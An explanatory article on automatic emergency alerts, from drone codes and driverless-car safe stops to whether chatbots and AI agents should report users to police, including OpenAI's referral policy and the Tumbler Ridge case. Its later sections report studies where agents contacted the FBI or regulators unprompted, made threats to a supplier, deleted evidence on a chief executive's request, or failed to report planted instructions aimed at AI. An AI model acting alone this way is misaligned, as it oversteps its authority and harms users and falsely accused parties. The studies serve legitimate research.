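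Code 7400 means that the ground pilot has lost the control link but the drone's next movements should be predictable, whereas 7700 declares an emergency. Onboard software has to select 7400 because the pilot can't change the code without the link. A transponder can send only one of these codes at a time, so if an engine then failed, the software would need to change to 7700 and the radar label would no longer show that the link was lost. The drone's operator should therefore telephone the controller with the information the code leaves out.

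Most small drones can't use either code. The ordinary US rules for small drones don't let them fly with a transponder on unless the FAA authorises it, because thousands of drones could crowd the radar system. They have Remote ID instead, a radio broadcast that people nearby can receive on a suitable phone or other device.

The FAA's 2021 Remote ID rule (14 CFR part 89) requires drones with built-in Remote ID equipment to broadcast their emergency status. The rule doesn't limit who or what may set that status. When the FAA proposed the rule, it explained that either the person flying or the drone itself could set the status, for example to report a lost link or a downed aircraft. Add-on Remote ID modules for older drones don't have to broadcast emergency status.

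This broadcast is a weak distress signal, because no rescue service has to listen for it and its range is short. A person under a falling drone is unlikely to be looking at a Remote ID app, so a loud siren would be more useful to them. The broadcast would help police afterwards. Drones with built-in Remote ID equipment also transmit the control station's position, so an officer could find the pilot and ask what went wrong.

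### Driverless cars and the safe stop

A driverless car that can't continue its journey tries to reach a "minimal risk condition". SAE International, which publishes the standard vocabulary for automated driving, defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The best place to stop depends on the fault. A car with a failing sensor may be able to reach a side street, but one with no steering may have to stop in its lane.

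Hazard lights warn other drivers about the stopped car. UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that can drive themselves while a person remains in the driver's seat, requires the system to turn them on at the start of an emergency stop of this kind. Nobody can tell from the lights whether the car has a flat tyre or a dying passenger, so someone still has to check.

Since 2021, German law has given that task to a "technical supervisor" outside the car, who must contact the occupants immediately when the car enters a minimal risk condition and take any steps needed to keep traffic safe. California's testing rules require a two-way voice link between passengers and a remote operator for serious failures. A later California law, whose requirements took effect in July 2026, adds a voice link for emergency workers beside the car and a dedicated telephone line to the company. None of these measures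 specifically requires the car to call an ambulance for a sick passenger.

In practice, the company usually receives the first alert. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, says in its safety report that its cars detect collisions and automatically notify its operations centre. Staff there can speak to passengers, and they check the alert before deciding whether to contact police or rescuers.

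An unconscious passenger may not set off any collision alarm, because the car can finish its journey normally. The first sign may be that the passenger doesn't get out. Suppose 1,000 passengers fail to get out, of whom ten are ill and the rest asleep. If a voice over the intercom wakes 950 of the sleepers, ten of the remaining 50 are ill. The chance of an emergency has risen from 1% to 20%, which easily justifies calling an ambulance. This check works much better than the countdown did on the ski slopes, because most healthy people in a quiet car will notice it.

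Staff can sometimes act sooner. In December 2025, a woman gave birth in a Waymo on the way to a hospital in San Francisco. Waymo said its support team had noticed unusual activity in the car, called the passenger and alerted 911. The taxi arrived at the hospital before emergency services could reach it. Waiting at the roadside for an ambulance would have been safer for the car but probably worse for the passengers.

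A stop meant to be safe can also injure someone. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to about 7 miles an hour. An investigation commissioned by Cruise found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and changed how they responded after a crash.

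The taxi detected the collision but misclassified it, and moving to the side of the road was the wrong response. An automatic message based on the same classification would have misled rescuers too. After a collision that might involve a person, a car should stay where it is unless that is clearly more dangerous, turn on its hazard lights and connect its staff to live cameras. If the staff can't establish within seconds that nobody is hurt, they should call the emergency services and report a collision with possible injuries, leaving out the software's guess about what the car hit.

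## Should a chatbot or AI agent alert someone without being asked?

A car that reports a collision has measured an impact, but a chatbot has only words to go on, and people type many things that aren't true. They write crime novels, make jokes, lie, and test the software. Even a sincere threat may not be carried out until next month, or ever. If police visit the person and no attack follows, nobody can tell whether the visit prevented one, so even counting the false alarms is hard.

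An alert about a conversation also reveals more than an alert about a crash. eCall's 140 bytes cover little beyond a car and its position, while a chat log can contain months of a person's private thoughts. The log may not contain an address, though. heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* asked which police force OpenAI would contact, since it could choose the local one only if the user had shared a location.

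A countdown that the user can cancel suits only some of these cases. Someone thinking of suicide could reasonably get a chance to object before the system alerts a friend, but someone planning a murder would always cancel the alert. Silence is usually weak evidence of danger too, because people also close apps when they get bored. The main advantage over a crash or an earthquake is that many threats leave hours or days for a person to read the conversation.

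### Who hears about a flagged conversation

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published the most about its practice. According to its August 2025 post *Helping people when they need it most*, a small team reviewed conversations in which the company's systems detected a user planning to harm others. The team could refer a case to the police if it found an imminent threat of serious physical harm. The company did not refer self-harm cases, citing privacy. Al-Sibai reported in Futurism, a technology site, that the disclosure made many people furious.

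The company's chief executive defended both halves of the policy a few weeks later. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) argued that conversations with AI deserve the kind of protection the law gives to talks with a doctor or lawyer, with exceptions such as threats to life. For teenagers, he put safety ahead of privacy. If a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to reach the parents, and would contact the authorities if it could not reach them and harm was imminent. In *Introducing parental controls* (2025), OpenAI accepted that some alerts to parents would be false and judged this better than staying silent.

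OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the process in more detail. Automated tools flag a conversation, and trained staff read it in context. They pass the most serious cases on for further investigation, which assesses the risk using structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible" risk to others, even if the user has not named a target, a weapon and a time.

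In May, OpenAI began letting adults nominate a friend or relative as a trusted contact, who has to accept the role (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). Since July, parents with linked accounts also get an alert if OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account over violence (Constantin, *ChatGPT teen safety*, 2026).

| Situation | Who receives an alert | What say the user has |
|---|---|---|
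| Adult at risk of self-harm, no trusted contact | Nobody; ChatGPT suggests helplines | Full |
| Adult at risk of self-harm, with a trusted contact | The contact, without any of the chat | Agrees in advance and gets a warning |
| Teenager in acute distress, linked to a parent | The parent, unless the parent has opted out | None, apart from unlinking the accounts |
| Anyone who seems about to harm others | The police | None |

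A person reviews the case before any of these alerts goes out.

A user who names a trusted contact is like a ship's master who authorises a float-free beacon before sailing, because the user agrees while calm to an alert they might refuse in a crisis. Users can remove their contact at any time, so they can presumably stop the message by doing so before the reviewers finish. OpenAI aims to finish each review in under an hour, which is soon enough for a friend to ring the same evening but could be too late after an overdose.

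Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published less. In a December 2025 post on users' well-being, it described software that detects talk of suicide or self-harm and displays a banner with helplines. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, reports that the company voluntarily referred two conversations to the police within six weeks and has published no threshold for doing so. In one, a user had allegedly threatened Anthropic's chief executive. A company has an obvious reason to be quick to report threats against its own staff, and a published threshold would let outsiders check whether it is as quick to protect other people.

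### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*. She then killed five students and an educator at the local secondary school before killing herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that about 25 other people were injured, and that OpenAI had detected and banned an account of hers the previous June without telling the police.

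Both software and people had reviewed that account. Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*, drawing on *Wall Street Journal* reporting, describes how about a dozen employees examined messages she had written over several days describing gun violence. Some thought Canadian authorities should know. The company's leaders decided that the messages did not show a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others, the standard for a referral.

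The attack came about eight months later, so the risk may well not have been imminent in June. If so, the reviewers correctly applied a flawed standard. Imminence is a sensible test for a crash, where the casualty needs help within minutes, but a warning about a plan is most useful well before anyone carries it out.

It is much less certain that a referral would have prevented the attack. Police had already visited the home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. But that history also strengthens the case for telling them, because OpenAI didn't have it and the police didn't have the messages. Either could look inconclusive alone. SFist's *ChatGPT Has Now Been Used In Two High-Profile, Violent Attacks* (2026) quotes Tim Marple, a former OpenAI investigator, who argues that police, not company staff, should decide whether a threat is credible.

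Banning the account had a drawback too. CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that the company found the shooter's second account only after police released her name. A ban may stop someone from using a product to plan violence, but they also learn from it that someone has been reading their chats, and it can leave the company unable to see what they do next.

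This case was harder than it looks in hindsight. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user* describes a meeting in the summer of 2025 at which staff discussed about ten difficult cases. OpenAI had reported a student in Tennessee who seemed to be planning a school shooting, but not a Texas teenager who spent hours role-playing one and uploaded pictures of himself with a gun and a map of his school. As far as employees knew, he had not harmed anyone. Any reporting rule broad enough to cover Van Rootselaar's messages would probably have covered the teenager's too, and many parents at his school would have wanted him reported.

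Altman apologised to the town for the failure to alert police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient", according to DW. Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* reports that the federal AI minister summoned company officials to Ottawa, and that OpenAI now has direct contact with the national police force's cybercrime centre. *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* (Bruno, 2026) notes that OpenAI told ministers it would refer the same account today under its revised protocol. Yet the April policy still requires a risk to be imminent and credible. The practice has changed much more than the wording, so outsiders can't work out the real threshold by reading the policy.

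Victims' families have filed seven lawsuits, and the province sued OpenAI in California on 21 September 2026, alleging that the company should have warned law enforcement. No court has decided whether OpenAI had a legal duty to do so.

Canada's federal government introduced an online safety bill, C-34, in June, but it had not become law by late September. CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026) says the bill would make chatbot companies act responsibly, reduce harmful content and set up crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence. Bruno says the protocols would interrupt certain conversations and direct the user to human help. That would do little about a user who doesn't want help. British Columbia welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted, according to the Winnipeg Free Press' *B.C. welcomes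 online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

### Two hundred referrals in three months

OpenAI used to refer about 15 to 30 cases a year to the police, according to Mint. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company made more than 200 between July and September. At that pace it would make over 800 a year, at least 27 times as many as before. Most of the increase must come from a lower threshold for referral, better detection or more users, because users are very unlikely to have become 27 times as dangerous.

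OpenAI says the referrals are disrupting violent plots. As Rijo points out, it has not said how many led to arrests, how many involved a specific target or which countries received them, so nobody outside the company can estimate what share of them identified real threats. OpenAI has promised a safety report in early 2027 but has not committed to including these figures.

One referral clearly identified a real danger. iFeng's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026) reports that a 25-year-old man in Florida told ChatGPT he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed two months of his messages to the local sheriff in May 2026. The woman had kept screenshots of threatening messages he had sent her directly, so detectives did not have to rely on the chat. He pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years'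 probation.

A Brazilian case is harder to judge. Police arrested a farmer they accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers. He spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies the accusation and argues that OpenAI supplied the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies.

The file in the Florida case also left out ChatGPT's replies, which can change how a user's words should be read. "I'll do it on Friday" might be a plan, or it might be a line for a character that the chatbot had just proposed. The replies could also show that ChatGPT had encouraged the user, which gives the company a reason to leave them out, whether or not that was its motive. When a company reports a conversation to the police, it should send both sides.

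Human review can also make it more likely that a real threat is missed. A woman in San Francisco is suing OpenAI over a former partner who stalked her. According to IBTimes UK's *Woman Says ChatGPT Helped Her 'Mentally Unstable' Stalker Find Her*, she alleges that automated tools flagged his account over mass-casualty weapons and a reviewer restored it. She says she also reported him to the company herself. If this is true, OpenAI had an automated flag and a complaint from a named victim about the same man. Two independent signs should count for much more than either one alone.

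### Agents that can send the message themselves

In all of these cases, OpenAI's staff decided whether to call the police. An AI agent, a model that can use tools such as email, could contact the police on its own. Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, showed that this can go badly. Each language model they tested ran a simulated vending machine business five times, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day.

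In its shortest run, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated an order as delivered before it had arrived. It couldn't restock the machine, and sales stopped. The model wrongly took ten days without sales to mean failure and announced that the business had closed. When the $2 fee kept appearing, it wrote to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center about an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime", and later claimed that $24 had been stolen. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its inventory once, too early, then accused a supplier of keeping its money without sending the goods and eventually gave the supplier one second to pay.

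Each step in the FBI run followed fairly sensibly from the one before. If the business really had closed, the charges would have been suspicious. The mistake was at the start, and a human shopkeeper would have found it by looking in the storeroom. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made this mistake even though it had the highest mean score of any model, well above the one person who tried the task. Both models date from 2024 and are much weaker than current ones, so the experiment shows one way an agent can fail but is little evidence of how often agents would fail like this today.

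Other tests give agents apparent evidence of serious wrongdoing and record whom they tell. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, describes a scenario in which the model saw documents suggesting that a drug company had falsified clinical trial data. The model had been instructed to act boldly in line with its values, and it emailed US regulators. *AI Snitches Get Glitches* (2026) describes SnitchBench, which measures how often agents contact authorities or the media after seeing evidence of great harm. The paper also finds that small changes to a prompt can cause leading models to report wrongdoing.

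*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025), by Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues, is probably the most careful study of what causes agents to report wrongdoing without being asked. Reporting rates varied widely between model families. They rose substantially when prompts encouraged the model to act morally, and fell when tasks were more complex or when the agent had extra tools and a clearer workflow that gave it something else to do. An alarm this sensitive to the wording of its instructions is hard to rely on, because two companies could install the same model and get very different numbers of reports to the police.

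Researchers invented the evidence in these tests, so a regulator who received one of the emails would have been dealing with a false alarm. Anyone who wanted to harass a company could assemble a similar folder of documents.

The opposite failure also occurs. In the scenario in *I must delete the evidence* (2026), an agent monitors messages at a fictional firm where an employee has discovered fraud. The chief executive harms the employee and asks the agent to delete the evidence. Some of the agents tested deleted it. An agent needs far less certainty to refuse that request than to call the police, because if its suspicion is wrong, the company just keeps a few files it didn't need.

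Telling the user is another modest step, but agents often don't take it unless asked. In *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?*, Guey, Jahangir and colleagues (2026) gave four models ordinary tasks, such as checking a reservation, and planted messages in the sources, addressed to another AI. Some were requests to do harm, such as cancelling the booking and hiding the change.

| Harmful messages | Told the user, without an instruction to report | Told the user, with one |
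|---|---|---|
| In plain English | 16 of 128 sessions | 127 of 128 |
| In a simple letter-substitution code | 0 of 128 | 70 of 128 |

The instruction was a single sentence asking the agent to mention messages addressed to other AI agents. For plain text, an employer who wants to hear about suspicious material can apparently get most of the benefit just by asking, without letting the agent contact anybody outside. The results for coded messages are less certain because a filter blocked many of Claude's sessions.

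Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders without permission could in principle be right once other options have run out. For now, it tells Claude to treat this as basically ruled out, because Claude's judgement isn't good enough yet, mistakes could be serious and society has no arrangements for handling reports from an AI. Claude can still object or decline to continue. It should also direct users to emergency services when a life is at risk, even if the business deploying it has given other instructions.

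OpenAI took a similar position in the September 2025 edition of its Model Spec, which listed whistleblowing among the goals a model should not pursue on its own account. If somebody was in imminent danger, the model could offer guidance and safety resources but should not take other action without explicit instructions. OpenAI reorganised the Spec in October 2026 around faithfulness to human intent, which does not suggest that models have more freedom to report people.

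Neither approach covers every case. For example, an agent that manages a frail person's calendar and email at home might read a message saying that its owner has collapsed. The owner would almost certainly want the agent to alert someone, and doing so wouldn't be whistleblowing. The simplest solution is for owners to give permission in advance, as people do when they switch on fall detection.

### What crisis lines do without consent

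Counsellors on suicide helplines have faced this decision for decades. Gould, Lake and colleagues (2016) studied reports on 491 calls to the US National Suicide Prevention Lifeline in which counsellors had judged the caller to be at imminent risk. On 76.4% of these calls, counsellors got the caller to cooperate in staying safe, and on 24.6% they sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation. The Lifeline, now called 988, says fewer than 2% of all its calls involve emergency services.

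Even in the most dangerous calls, counsellors could usually persuade the caller. The study relied on the counsellors' own reports and can't show whether sending help without consent saved lives. Comparing callers who consented with those who didn't wouldn't show this either, because counsellors overrode the people who seemed least willing to stay safe.

Trans Lifeline, a helpline run by transgender people, does not call emergency services without the caller's consent, because many of its callers fear the police or have had bad experiences in hospital. Defenders of intervening without consent reply that a caller who has overdosed may soon be unable to give it. This objection is as strong here as it is against requiring confirmation before sending an alert after a crash.

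A chatbot can use part of the counsellors' method. Unlike a crash sensor, it can ask whether the person is alone, whether they have taken anything and whom they would like it to call. A chatbot reading text can't hear slurred speech as a counsellor can, but someone who types that they have swallowed the pills and then stops answering has given strong evidence of an emergency. Under OpenAI's published rules, nobody else is told if that person is an adult without a trusted contact.

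### Lives saved and confidences lost

The case for automatic alerts is strongest when the person in danger cannot ask for help, for example because they are unconscious or don't know that someone plans to harm them. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) describes a 29-year-old woman who asked ChatGPT to help write her suicide note. ChatGPT did not encourage her, but it alerted nobody, whereas a human therapist would have had to report the danger. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted by SFist, makes the same comparison for threats to others, saying that a therapist who knows someone will get hurt has an obligation to warn that person.

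The usual reply is that people confide because they expect privacy. Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026) raises this worry about the Florida case, and research on therapy gives it some support. Blanchard and Farber (2018) asked 66 clients why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists. Seventy per cent feared practical consequences, especially being hospitalised against their will. The study doesn't show how common concealment is, because everyone in the sample had concealed something.

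Evidence about threats to others supports the same conclusion. US states began requiring therapists to warn potential victims after a California court's *Tarasoff* decision in 1976. Edwards (2014) compared states that adopted such laws at different times and estimated that a mandatory duty raised homicides by about 5%. Patients may have told therapists less, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients, much as a chatbot company bans dangerous users. Laws and crime rates vary between states for many other reasons, so one estimate is weak evidence, but it is enough to show that a duty to warn could lead to more deaths.

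Whether alerts do more good than harm depends on how many people stop confiding because of them. As an invented example, suppose that for every 1,000 troubled people who confide in a chatbot, talking to it keeps eight from serious harm, and alerts would save two more. If a fifth of those people stopped confiding, the remaining 800 would include eight kept from harm, the same number as without alerts. Alerts would therefore help overall only if fewer than a fifth stopped. Talking to a chatbot may do some users no good, however, and if they stop confiding, little is lost except the chance to detect the danger. Companies could measure part of the effect by checking whether users write less about suicide after turning on a trusted contact.

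Police visits can do harm even when the concern is real. OpenAI's staff worried about the distress to a young person and their family when officers arrive unannounced. In the *Washington Post*'s count of fatal police shootings in the United States, roughly a fifth of the people killed showed signs of mental illness. Supporters of alerts can answer that alerts need not go to armed officers. Contacting a friend, or a crisis team that phones first, would be enough in most self-harm cases, but there are fewer alternatives to police when someone has a credible plan to attack a school.

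Marple suggests that AI companies file suspicious activity reports, as banks do, and let investigators sort them out. The banks' experience is discouraging. US banks and other financial businesses together file more than four million such reports a year. When a trade group surveyed a sample of banks in 2018, it found that investigators had followed up about 4% of those banks' reports. Banks dislike the paperwork, so the figure deserves some caution. Still, real attacks are rare, so the same outcome is likely for chatbots, and a report of a real threat could go unread among thousands of reports about short stories.

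People could also trigger false alerts on purpose. Someone with access to a former partner's account could type a few threats and wait for the police, much as hoaxers already use phone calls to send armed officers to strangers' homes. Planted documents could also trigger a false alert from an agent that reads email. Supporters reply that hoax calls haven't led anyone to abolish 911. But a dispatcher knows that a stranger is making the accusation, while a chat log looks like the account owner's confession. Before anyone sends police to a home, a reviewer should at least check whether the threats came from the owner's usual device and fit the rest of the conversation.
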